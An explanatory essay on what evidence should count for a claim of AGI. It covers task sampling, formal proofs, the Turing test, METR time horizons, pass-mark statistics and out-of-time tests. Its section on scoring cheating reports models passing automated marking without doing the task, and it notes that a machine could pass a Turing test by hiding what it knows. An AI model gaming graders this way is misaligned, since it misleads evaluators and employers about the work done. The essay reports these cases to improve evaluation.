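# What would count as convincing evidence of AGI: test designs, pass marks and their limits

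## What a test for general competence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general competence at roughly human level, one that could take on most kinds of intellectual work, unlike a chess or translation program, which does only one. Researchers agree on roughly this much, but they differ over which tasks the claim covers, whether those include physical work, and which humans set the standard. These differences matter in practice when a developer announces that its system is AGI. Customers, investors and regulators cannot watch the system attempt everything a general system should manage, and the developer has an interest in having its claim accepted. They need to know what evidence should persuade them, preferably before they see any.

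Developers often offer benchmark scores as evidence of AGI. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with agreed marking rules, and a high score shows that the system solved those problems under those conditions. A claim of AGI covers much more, including work that nobody has yet tested the system on.

### The case for testing real work

Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, concedes that no method evaluates a finished AGI perfectly. Researchers run small tests that indicate, at best, whether the field is moving in the right direction. He criticises them for starting with an intuition about what intelligence is, turning it into an artificial task, and treating success on the task as a sign of intelligence as a whole. Early examples were conversation and games in which both players see the entire position. Machines learned to do many such tasks but still could not do a complete human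 job, and researchers kept revising their opinion on whether a given task had required intelligence at all. A more recent attempt uses abstract pattern puzzles, similar to IQ tests and meant to prevent success through memorisation. Language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text) have been making progress on these too, so Hawkins doubts that the puzzles will prove more decisive than the games.

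Hawkins attributes this record to a mismatch between wanting agents that can do arbitrary human jobs and assessing them on narrow individual tasks. He thinks developers should demonstrate AGI by showing that the system reliably does the kinds of digital work an employer would give it. His model is data science, whose practitioners have to show a bank or an insurer that a predictive system will work reliably in use. Their main rule is to keep test data out of the training data. Hawkins notes that test answers or close equivalents can leak into a system without outright copying, through training sets that developers build to suit a benchmark, coding errors, or repeated queries against the same test set. He applies the same practices to AGI by proposing tests that use work that postdates the training data, subjects missing from it, and office cases in which the right move is to defer.

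The argument is stronger as a criticism of past tests than as a case for their replacement. A series of artificial tasks turned out to be poor proxies, but this does not prove that every artificial task must be one. Real work is also a sample. A tester who watches a system do the accounts no longer has to infer from puzzles how it would do that job, but still has to infer from the accounts how it would do all other jobs. Hawkins also gives no pass mark, so an outsider who accepted his whole approach would still not know which result should change their mind.

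### Why no test can examine the whole

The task population, meaning all the tasks that a claim of generality covers, has no limit because tasks can be combined into new ones. Even if general work drew on only 1,000 elementary skills, there would be a million ordered pairs of them and a billion ordered triples, and an ordinary office job uses more than three skills in sequence. Nobody can therefore list every task or test a system on all of them.

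The list would also go out of date. Tax codes, software and professions change, so a system that handled every clerical task of 2020 might be given forms in 2026 that follow different rules. Testing would date the list faster, because developers can train for any task that appears in a public test.

Testers therefore have to use a finite sample of tasks and infer how a system would do on the rest. Pollsters also rely on samples, but they can often draw names at random from something like an electoral roll, and no comparable list of human tasks exists. Testers pick tasks that they can describe briefly, mark quickly and afford, and such tasks may well suit AI systems. A larger sample chosen the same way does not fix this, because results on well-defined problems are poor evidence of how a system would handle messy ones, however many problems are used.

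An outsider can pass a system that lacks general competence (false acceptance) or fail one that has it (false rejection). A stricter pass mark makes false acceptance rarer but false rejection more common, so only better evidence can reduce both.

Some tests can show that a system lacks general intelligence but can't show that it has it. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve requirements, each with its own test on streams of ten-bit signals. Among them are that a system start out uninformed and that its state follow deterministically from its inputs. Failing any test rules a system out. Passing them all is inconclusive, because the tests are public and an engineer could build a system around them. A pass would be meaningful only if the system's makers did not know the tests, and Šprogar knows of no such pass. A failure, in turn, rules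 a system out only if the requirements are necessary, which is his hypothesis. A system that did every office job well but learned with some randomness would fail the determinism test, and that would be a reason to doubt the test.

### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) claims that AGI is undefined without a stated set of tasks, and that no computable procedure can certify it soundly and completely. Taken at face value, these claims would make testing for AGI futile, so the proofs deserve a close look.

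On his definition an agent A is AGI only relative to four things: a family of tasks T, a probability distribution μ that gives each task its weight, a performance measure Π, and a budget B of computation, memory, practice, time and tools. Nine axioms then have to hold. The simplest, breadth, reads:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn at random according to μ.

If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, for example, the agent must score at least 80 out of 100 on tasks that make up at least 95% of the total weight. The other axioms require the agent to learn within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, succeed on combined tasks, stay robust to small changes, pursue broadly stated goals, make good use of tools, have well-calibrated confidence and adhere to constraints.

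A simple example proves the relativity result. An agent that does well on one task and badly on another passes if all the weight is on the first and fails if it is all on the second. The proof is correct, though a distribution with only one task hardly tests generality. The result matters more in realistic cases, where the same system can pass under a population that leans towards programming and fail under one that leans towards nursing. Majumdar also shows that the agent's lowest average score across all possible weightings equals its score on its worst task. Requiring competence under every weighting therefore means requiring it on every task, a standard no human meets.

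His fragility result starts with a system that passes, then mixes in a task it fails. If the system already fails a share f of the tasks, and the bad task receives weight η, the new failure rate is (1 − η)f + η. The system fails on breadth once this exceeds the tolerance δ. He refers to "arbitrarily small perturbations" in the abstract, but the theorem requires η to be larger than δ. With a 5% tolerance, a system with no failures would still pass if the bad task had less than 5% of the weight, while one that already failed 4% of the tasks would fail at a weight of just over 1%. An outsider should therefore ask by how much a system passed, since a narrow pass may not survive a slightly different choice of tasks.

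Two further results are weaker than they look. Majumdar argues that robustness fails whenever some small change to the tasks does harm with any probability above zero, but the last step of his proof works only if the tolerance for such failures is exactly zero. With a tolerance of 5%, a system could suffer harm on 1% of tasks and still be within bounds. He also argues that no finite record of tests can settle the matter for every possible distribution of tasks. His proof compares a population that lacks a task the system fails with one that gives that task more than the tolerated weight, and relies on the chance that a sample misses it. At a 5% tolerance, 100 random draws would miss it less than 1% of the time. Cases near the tolerance remain hard, since no modest sample can distinguish a failure rate of 4.9% from one of 5.1%. But the general impossibility result applies only if the tester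 assumes nothing about which tasks count.

The claim about certification rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It shows that no program can always determine correctly from another program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does. Majumdar infers that no procedure can always determine correctly from an agent's code whether it is an AGI, and that an agent cannot do this for itself either. An outsider needs only evidence about one system, which they can get by running it, and can accept a small chance of error. Rice's theorem also applies to the property of sorting lists correctly, and engineers test sorting programs every day. It is also doubtful that the theorem fits his definition, because it concerns programs that may run forever and his agents work within fixed limits. For a finite list of tasks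 with a time limit, every run ends, and a tester could in principle do them all.

One inequality in the paper has a practical use. Suppose an agent practises on n tasks and retains an amount of information I about those particular tasks. The expected gap between its average score on the practised tasks and its average over the whole population is then at most √(2I/n), with scores between 0 and 1. If the agent retains about 7 bits from 1,000 tasks (5 in the natural units the formula uses), the gap is at most 0.1. The limit on the gap shrinks as the agent retains less about the specific tasks, so a small I makes its score on them a better guide to its score in general. Majumdar draws the opposite conclusion, that observed gains cannot certify broad transfer when I is small. The inequality gives no such guarantee for a system that has memorised the test, which is Hawkins's worry about leakage.

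For practical testing, Majumdar's work implies that a claim of AGI, or a forecast of its arrival, is incomplete until someone states the tasks, their weights, the scoring and the resources. Once these are stated, the proofs do not rule out testing on a sample of the tasks.

### Reliable work and underlying capacity

Hawkins uses "competence" in its everyday sense, in which a competent bookkeeper gets the books right week after week. Cognitive scientists use the word for an underlying capacity, and contrast it with performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) trace the contrast to the linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) and cite the psychologist Chaz Firestone's argument (2020) that comparisons between humans and machines should respect it. In their example, a child fails a test of whether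 she understands that another person can be mistaken (a false-belief test) only because the wording of the question confused her. A language model can likewise fail because of the prompt's format. Comparisons can also be lopsided, as when the human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

A system can be competent in either sense without being competent in the other. It may have the capacity to do a task and still fail a third of the time, perhaps because the harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and context, drops information. An employer would not call that system competent. Conversely, a system may answer correctly from memory or from a superficial cue. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the same test answer can result from tracking beliefs or from items in the training data, and that varying the format narrows the possibilities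 without giving direct evidence.

The decision to hand over work to a system depends on its reliability, which an outsider can observe. Its capacity matters for predicting how it will do on tasks that nobody has tested. Success on the tested tasks is a reason to expect success elsewhere if it comes from a general skill, but not if the system has memorised the answers. Judging capacity requires caution about failures as well as successes. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against reading human traits into a machine too readily, and equally against dismissing an ability because the machine exercises it in an unfamiliar way or misses a standard that people would miss too.

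### The Turing test as a precedent

The oldest proposal for judging machines by what they do shows how a machine can pass a test without settling the question the test was meant to answer. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. According to *Understanding Is a Process*, he did so partly because thinking is so hard to define. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing thought conversation could test almost any field of human endeavour.

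Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. In each game, an interrogator held simultaneous conversations with a human and a machine. When OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a young, introverted person who uses slang and knows internet culture, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With only a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator, the figure was 36%. It was 23% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, so the interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

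Few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was therefore a general intelligence, perhaps because the transcripts show little testing of general competence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%, whereas Turing had hoped that an interrogator free to ask anything would cover the whole of human competence. The reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style and the flow of the exchange more than intellect. Some judged a witness to be human because it had made a mistake or did not know something, so a machine could win by hiding what it knew. Longer games do not remove the doubt. UC San Diego's article on the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, reports that models also passed in 15-minute conversations, and in it Bergen comments that the test is increasingly a measure of humanlikeness.

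### The five parts of a criterion

A usable criterion has to specify, before the test begins, which tasks the test is meant to represent, who or what the system is compared with, what result counts as a pass, what conditions the test runs under and who certifies the outcome.

A test for general competence first has to define the population of tasks it covers, because every result is an inference about that population. Turing left the choice of tasks to the interrogator. A claim about AGI might instead cover all computer-based jobs in an economy. Weighting those jobs by the hours people spend on them would define a different population and could change the verdict.

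The comparator is the group of humans whose performance sets the standard. Majumdar objects that "human level" has no fixed meaning, since people vary in education, culture and access to tools. That is a good reason to name the group and say what help its members may use. A system may match a median adult but fall far short of a working professional or the best specialist in the world.

The acceptance threshold is the result that counts as a pass. Jones and Bergen required that the machine's win rate not be significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 without its persona met that condition with the online participants, winning 42% of 76 games, but not with the undergraduates. This kind of threshold is easier to meet with fewer games. Had the model won 42% of four times as many, its win rate would have been significantly below 50%.

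Test conditions cover the time limit, the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the help that people give, which is easy to overlook. Hawkins grades this help by agency level, which is how much of the problem the system must find and define for itself. At low agency, a person specifies the problem and what the solution should include. At medium agency, the person names only the type of problem, and at high agency, only the general field. By that scale, the persona that models were given in the Turing test was considerable help. Bergen remarked that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

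The certifier runs or checks the test and announces the verdict. Even well-meaning judges differ. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing the same persona with both groups, won 65% of its games against the online participants and 45% against the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and released the full transcripts, so a sceptic can recount the verdicts. Outsiders can't check the result this way when a developer tests its own system in private and chooses the pass mark after seeing the score.

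## How often a system must succeed, and how many trials can show it

An acceptance threshold has to state how often the system must succeed, and the tester then needs enough trials to show that it does. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists measures of task duration among the tests researchers have proposed for AGI, and finds that no test is generally accepted. The best-known measure of task duration comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR publishes its results at two success rates.

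### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For the original study, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, its researchers combined three sets of tasks. The easiest were 66 single steps of software work lasting between one and 30 seconds, and the hardest were problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Human completion times put all of them on a common scale. Each model then attempted the tasks, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its success rates. Such a curve can take this form:

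p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8 on the same curve.

A five-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take people about five hours, and METR's tasks are mostly software engineering. It does not mean that the model works for five hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in that time. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If those people took twice as long as working professionals generally do, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

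### Succeeding half the time or four times in five

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a few months earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR's report as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The newer model's horizon is about twice as long at 50% success, but only slightly longer at 80%.

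The formula also gives horizons at higher success rates. METR estimated the first two rows of the table below, and the other two come from putting those figures into the formula.

| Required success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 27 min |
| 90% (calculated) | 9 min | 7 min |
| 99% (calculated) | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

By this calculation, GPT-5 is the better model for anyone who needs 90% success. The seven seconds is only a rough figure, because a few faulty short tasks would flatten the curve and drastically shorten the 99% horizon. Still, a 50% horizon is clearly a poor guide to the length of task a model can do reliably.

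Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, made the same complaint when METR estimated the time horizon of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, at about 16 hours. He called a 50% success rate a low bar and pointed out that there were no data at 95% or 99%. The objection is fair if the horizon is treated as a measure of reliability. It is weaker when the horizon is used to compare models over time, as METR does, because a model both succeeds and fails often around the middle of the curve.

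### Too few long tasks

A suite of tasks can locate a model's horizon only if it includes tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which left METR with little basis for an upper limit. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12 hours literally, because there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones and the human times for the long ones are more often guesses.

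METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concedes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. By then METR (2026) had introduced a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on it, with results that mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But only five of the new suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. A model that succeeds 55% of the time would complete all five about once in twenty tries, so a perfect score on them would barely rule out a success rate of 50%.

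METR has since added longer tasks, and it published its latest update in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a second-hand figure from The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update also included open-ended work, which a claim of general competence covers too, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

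### How to score cheating

A tester also has to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The three differ only in how METR scored cheating, meaning attempts in which the model passed the automated marking without doing the task as intended. METR warned that the figures were not robust.

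Counting these attempts as failures must give the lowest horizon, counting them as successes must give the highest, and leaving them out gives one in between. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% reduced Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of about 11.

An employer should use the lowest figure, because work that only looks finished still has to be done. Someone interested in the model's underlying capacity could argue that a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating doesn't resolve this, because a model may cheat most on tasks it can't otherwise do, and the remaining tasks would then be easier than the full set. The two larger figures are also far longer than nearly all the tasks in the suite, so they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the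 curve. Unless the rule for cheating is fixed beforehand, a developer can report seven weeks of work and a critic little more than a day from the same attempts.

### How many successes in a row

METR's horizons are estimates. To accept a system, a tester needs good evidence that its success rate is above a stated bar, and the simplest test allows no failures. A system with true success rate r succeeds n times in a row with probability r^n, if the trials are independent. For 95% confidence, the tester chooses n so that a system exactly at the bar would pass at most 5% of the time:

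r^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)

For a required success rate of 80%, this comes to 14 trials. A rate of 90% takes 29, 99% takes 299, and 99.9% takes 2,995. Cutting the tolerated failure rate tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

The test limits false acceptance to 5%, but it often rejects good systems. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails only a tenth as often as a 99% bar allows. Its chance of completing 299 trials without a failure is 0.999^299, or about 0.74, so it fails the test about one time in four. A system whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit is rejected about as often at the other bars.

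Such tests need a lot of expert time when the tasks are long. If one expert had to do each of 299 sixteen-hour tasks to establish a human standard, the work would take 4,784 hours, or more than two working years. With a pass mark of 99.9%, it would take more than twenty working years.

The difficulty grows when the claim is about general competence. Suppose a tester divides office work into twenty areas and requires 299 successes in a row in each. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time in every area has a one in 400 chance of passing all twenty. To have a 95% chance, it could fail no more than about once in 117,000 attempts.

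People would do no better, since a professional who gets 95% of cases right would have about a two in ten million chance of passing a 299-trial test that allows no failures. If AGI means roughly human-level competence, the tester should first measure how often the people used for comparison succeed. A stricter bar may be sensible for a system that controls something dangerous, but failing it would not show that the system falls short of human level.

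The tester could save trials by spreading 299 of them over all twenty areas, about 15 in each. A pass would then show only that the average success rate is above 99%. A system that failed 15% of the time in one area could still reach that average if it never failed in the other nineteen. Averages across different mental abilities can hide weaknesses in the same way.

### Allowing some failures

A tester can allow a few failures to avoid rejecting a good system for one slip. Allowing one failure in 299 trials, rather than none, raises the chance that a system with a 99.9% success rate passes from 74% to 96%. But it also raises the chance that a system with a success rate of exactly 99% passes from 5% to 20%.

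More trials can bring false acceptance back down. Each row of the next table describes a test that a system with a 99% success rate passes at most 5% of the time. The last two columns give the chances for a system with a 99.9% success rate.

| Failures allowed per area | Trials per area | Trials for twenty areas | Chance of passing one area | Chance of passing all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5,980 | 0.74 | 0.0025 |
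| 1 | 473 | 9,460 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 628 | 12,560 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 773 | 15,460 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 913 | 18,260 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

With about three times as many trials, the good system goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain acceptance, and the test stays just as strict on a system at the bar. If the tester can't run the extra trials, someone has to choose whether to risk more false rejections or more false acceptances. A company buying an assistant whose work its staff will check might tolerate more false acceptances than a regulator deciding whether a system may run unsupervised.

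These figures assume the developer takes the test once. If it submits ten versions of a system, each with a true success rate exactly at the bar, and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A certifier therefore needs to know about the failed submissions as well as the successful one.

### When the arithmetic fails

The calculations assume that trials are independent and that the tested tasks represent the whole task population. Repeating the same task can violate both assumptions. For example, a system might always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest. A tester who picks one task at random and repeats it 299 times then has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, which would seem to show a success rate above 99%.

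Real systems are less extreme, but their failures do cluster. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet, run five times on each of 87 tasks, succeeded in 19.3% of individual runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, Sonnet would have passed all five runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It passed all five on 12 tasks (13.8%) and some but not all on another 12.

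Differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation in Sonnet's scores. To find the effective number of independent trials, statisticians divide the total number of runs by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the share of variation that lies between tasks. Five runs on each of 87 tasks make 435 runs, but with ρ at 0.78 they are equivalent to only about 106 independent trials. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats variation between runs separately from differences between tasks. A tester measuring general competence will usually learn more from a new task than from another run of an old one.

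Some repetition is still necessary, because a model's results can change even when the tester changes nothing. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models answered 6,596 versions of 902 school mathematics problems twice. Both runs used the same settings, which made each model always choose its most likely next word, yet between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed between runs. This much variation is a serious problem for a pass mark of 99.9%, though it hardly matters for one of 80%.

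Running more trials does not help if the tasks are unrepresentative of real work. Witkin cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: software scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's measurements with OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

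Grading errors can also change the test result. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) treats an AI grader as having its own rates of false acceptance and false rejection, which testers can estimate by comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts. If a test allows no failures and the grader wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, a flawless system has only a 5% chance of passing 299 trials. If the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, a system that succeeds 98% of the time appears to succeed 99% of the time.

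### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures with similar names for repeated attempts. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a task counts toward pass@3 if at least one of three attempts succeeds, and toward pass^3 only if all three do. A tester with more than three attempts can estimate both. Suppose a system succeeds in four attempts out of five. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, since any three attempts include a success.

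The choice of measure can change how capable a model appears. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on 119 cases from xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at least once in three attempts on 38.7% of the cases (pass@3), but in all three attempts on only 5.9% (pass^3). Small samples make the stricter measure especially unstable. In random subsets of ten cases, the model's pass^3 was zero about half the time, which could lead a tester to conclude that it never succeeds consistently.

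Counting only the best attempt can also hide progress. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the root causes of faults, with three passes through the cases for each. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved on some passes and missed on others was 32–36% for Luna and 7–8% for Sol. Sol's main advantage was consistency, which matters to someone delegating the work. Consistency on specialised work can still improve. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the best pass^3 (success on all three attempts) across 17 engineering tasks was 78.8%, by Claude Opus 5.

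Google DeepMind applied the same idea to simple tasks in a benchmark introduced in November 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The technical report, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), describes 544 prompts arranged in 136 families of four closely related ones. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The report compares family pass@4, which credits a model for succeeding at least once, with family pass^4, which requires consistent success across the family.

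The top five of 18 models were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts and reached 100% on family pass@4, which requires at least one success in four. On family pass^4, which requires all four to succeed, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between these two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

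A low error rate is enough to produce a gap of this size for the leading models. If each attempt has a 96% to 98% chance of success, four independent attempts all succeed 85% to 92% of the time. Such errors would still matter in longer work, because a system with a 97% chance of success at each step gets through twenty independent steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

The benchmark is better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family of prompts from a seed prompt, which they kept only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers judged that a failure would look absurd. Models would therefore probably score higher on a fair sample of easy tasks. The prompts also need only one reply and no outside tools, so success on them would reveal little about week-long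 projects. Even a perfect record on all 136 families would show, at 95% confidence, only that a model succeeds on more than 97.8% of families like these.

Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, so many people may still be unable to do them, and those who can may occasionally slip. A person with a 97% chance of getting each prompt right would make at least one mistake in about 11% of the families. Human level on this test is therefore the family pass^4 that people achieve under the same conditions, which may well be below 100%.

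## Tests on work produced after the training data ends

A long run of successes proves little if the system has already seen the answers. An out-of-time test guards against this by requiring the system to match work newer than anything it learned from. Hawkins takes the method from forecasting, where an analyst fits a model to data up to a certain date and scores it only on later data.

### Reinventing Bitcoin

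The tester chooses a piece of human work, restricts all training data to earlier dates, gives the system the material that the people who produced the work had, and asks for equivalent work. The restriction covers both the initial training on bulk text and fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Hawkins's example is the October 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, published under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. He chose it because it needed no experiments and solved an open problem by combining the work of many researchers.

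The problem was that anyone can copy a digital coin and spend it twice, and earlier schemes generally relied on a bank or central server to catch the second payment. Nakamoto's design gives everyone the same public record of payments. Computers compete to add to it by solving puzzles that take a lot of computation, and users accept the version with the most computation behind it, so a cheat would need more computing power than everyone else combined. The paper cites eight works, including one on using such puzzles against spam and several on time-stamping documents. A tester would train a system on text from before October 2008, supply those eight works and see whether it produced an equivalent design.

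How much a success would mean depends on the prompt. Hawkins does not write out prompts for Bitcoin, but his definitions of the three agency levels suggest something like these:

| Agency level | What the tester supplies | Possible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The problem and what to include | Design electronic cash that needs no bank and that nobody can spend twice. Use a public record and computational puzzles, and calculate an attacker's chance of success. |
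| Medium | The type of problem | Find a way for strangers to pay each other online without an intermediary they have to trust. |
| High | The general field | Find an important unsolved problem in cryptography and solve it. |

The low-agency prompt describes most of the invention, which leaves the system mainly the engineering. At medium agency, the system has to discover that a public record and puzzles that take a lot of computation solve the problem together. At high agency, it also has to choose the problem, and it may well choose a different one. Its work could then be as good as Nakamoto's but look nothing like Bitcoin, so judges would have to rate it on its merits. Comparison with a known target therefore works best at low and medium agency. Hawkins accepts that writing a paper on a given topic from given references is a fairly constrained task. The head of a research group has to find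 the references, and the gap between them, without being told where to look.

### What would count as a pass

Hawkins asks for solutions equal or equivalent to the human ones but states no pass mark. For a pass mark to be usable, the tester would need to publish a list of targets before running the system. Otherwise a developer could try a hundred inventions and report only the three that worked.

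Judges should not know whether a person or a machine produced the work. This is impossible with Bitcoin, because any expert would recognise the original. Less famous work avoids this problem, and the training data probably contains fewer discussions of it, but reproducing it is less impressive.

The judges also need a rule for solutions that differ from the original. For a design like Bitcoin, the tester could list the properties that matter: users need no trusted party, nobody can spend a coin twice without controlling most of the computing power, and newcomers can check the record themselves. A system that achieved all this in another way should pass. The judges also should not assume that the human solution is correct. An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 problems in a test that included unpublished physics problems, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*.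 Some of its answers differed from the experts' solutions, and when the researchers checked their own steps they found small errors in some of them, so a marker who only compared answers would have marked correct work as wrong.

The hardest thing to establish is a human success rate. Thousands of cryptographers could have read the same eight works, and only Nakamoto is known to have arrived at Bitcoin. The success rate among working cryptographers was therefore close to zero on this target, and a system that failed to reinvent Bitcoin might still be at their level. Nobody can measure the rate properly today, because cryptographers now know the answer. The tester needs many targets that the comparison group has not seen. Suppose professionals match 30% of the targets and the tester will accept a system that is less than 10 percentage points worse. If the tester allows a 5% risk of accepting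 a system that falls short of that standard, each side needs about 260 independent attempts for a system as good as the professionals to have an 80% chance of passing.

### Hindsight and leakage

Unlike Nakamoto, a tester who picks Bitcoin as a target already knows that the problem had a solution in 2008 and which papers led to it. There are more than 10^27 ways to choose eight papers from a field of 10,000, so giving the system the eight papers on the reference list spares it an enormous search. Supplying the field's whole literature would be fairer. The tester could also include problems that nobody could have solved at the time, for which the right response is to report no progress.

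Filtering documents by date is also unreliable, because a web page from 2005 may have later comments and a scanned book may have a modern preface. The prompt can also leak hints about the answer, since a tester who knows it tends to mention the facts that turned out to matter.

Retraining a large model for every target is expensive, so an alternative is to test an existing model and hide the target from it. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead disguise landmark results by rewriting them as puzzles without the field's technical vocabulary.

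An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that replacing names with arbitrary labels disguises some discoveries but not others. An OpenAI model was asked to identify which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, in three historical episodes and two constructed ones. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the names left in, but in only 48% with arbitrary labels, about what guessing would give. On relativity it still scored 100% with the labels, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever letters are used.

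The fall from 87% to 48% probably overstates how much the model had relied on memory. On the two constructed episodes, which the model could not have read about in any history, accuracy fell even further, from 83% to 25%, so the names must have helped in other ways, perhaps by indicating what kind of thing each quantity was. Disguising a problem can make it harder as well as less familiar, so a poor score on a disguised problem doesn't prove that the model had only memorised the original.

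### General relativity from a 1911 library

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test of whether a system trained on nothing later than 1911 can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* dates this "Einstein test" proposal to early 2026. In remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he gives no cutoff year and asks whether a system could come up with relativity "with the information that he [Einstein] had", or invent the game of Go rather than just play it.

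General relativity is easier to mark than Bitcoin because the theory yields numbers. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes explaining a known result from predicting a new one. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein's theory gave this figure without adjustment. It also predicted that starlight passing the Sun bends by twice the Newtonian amount, which astronomers first checked during an eclipse in 1919.

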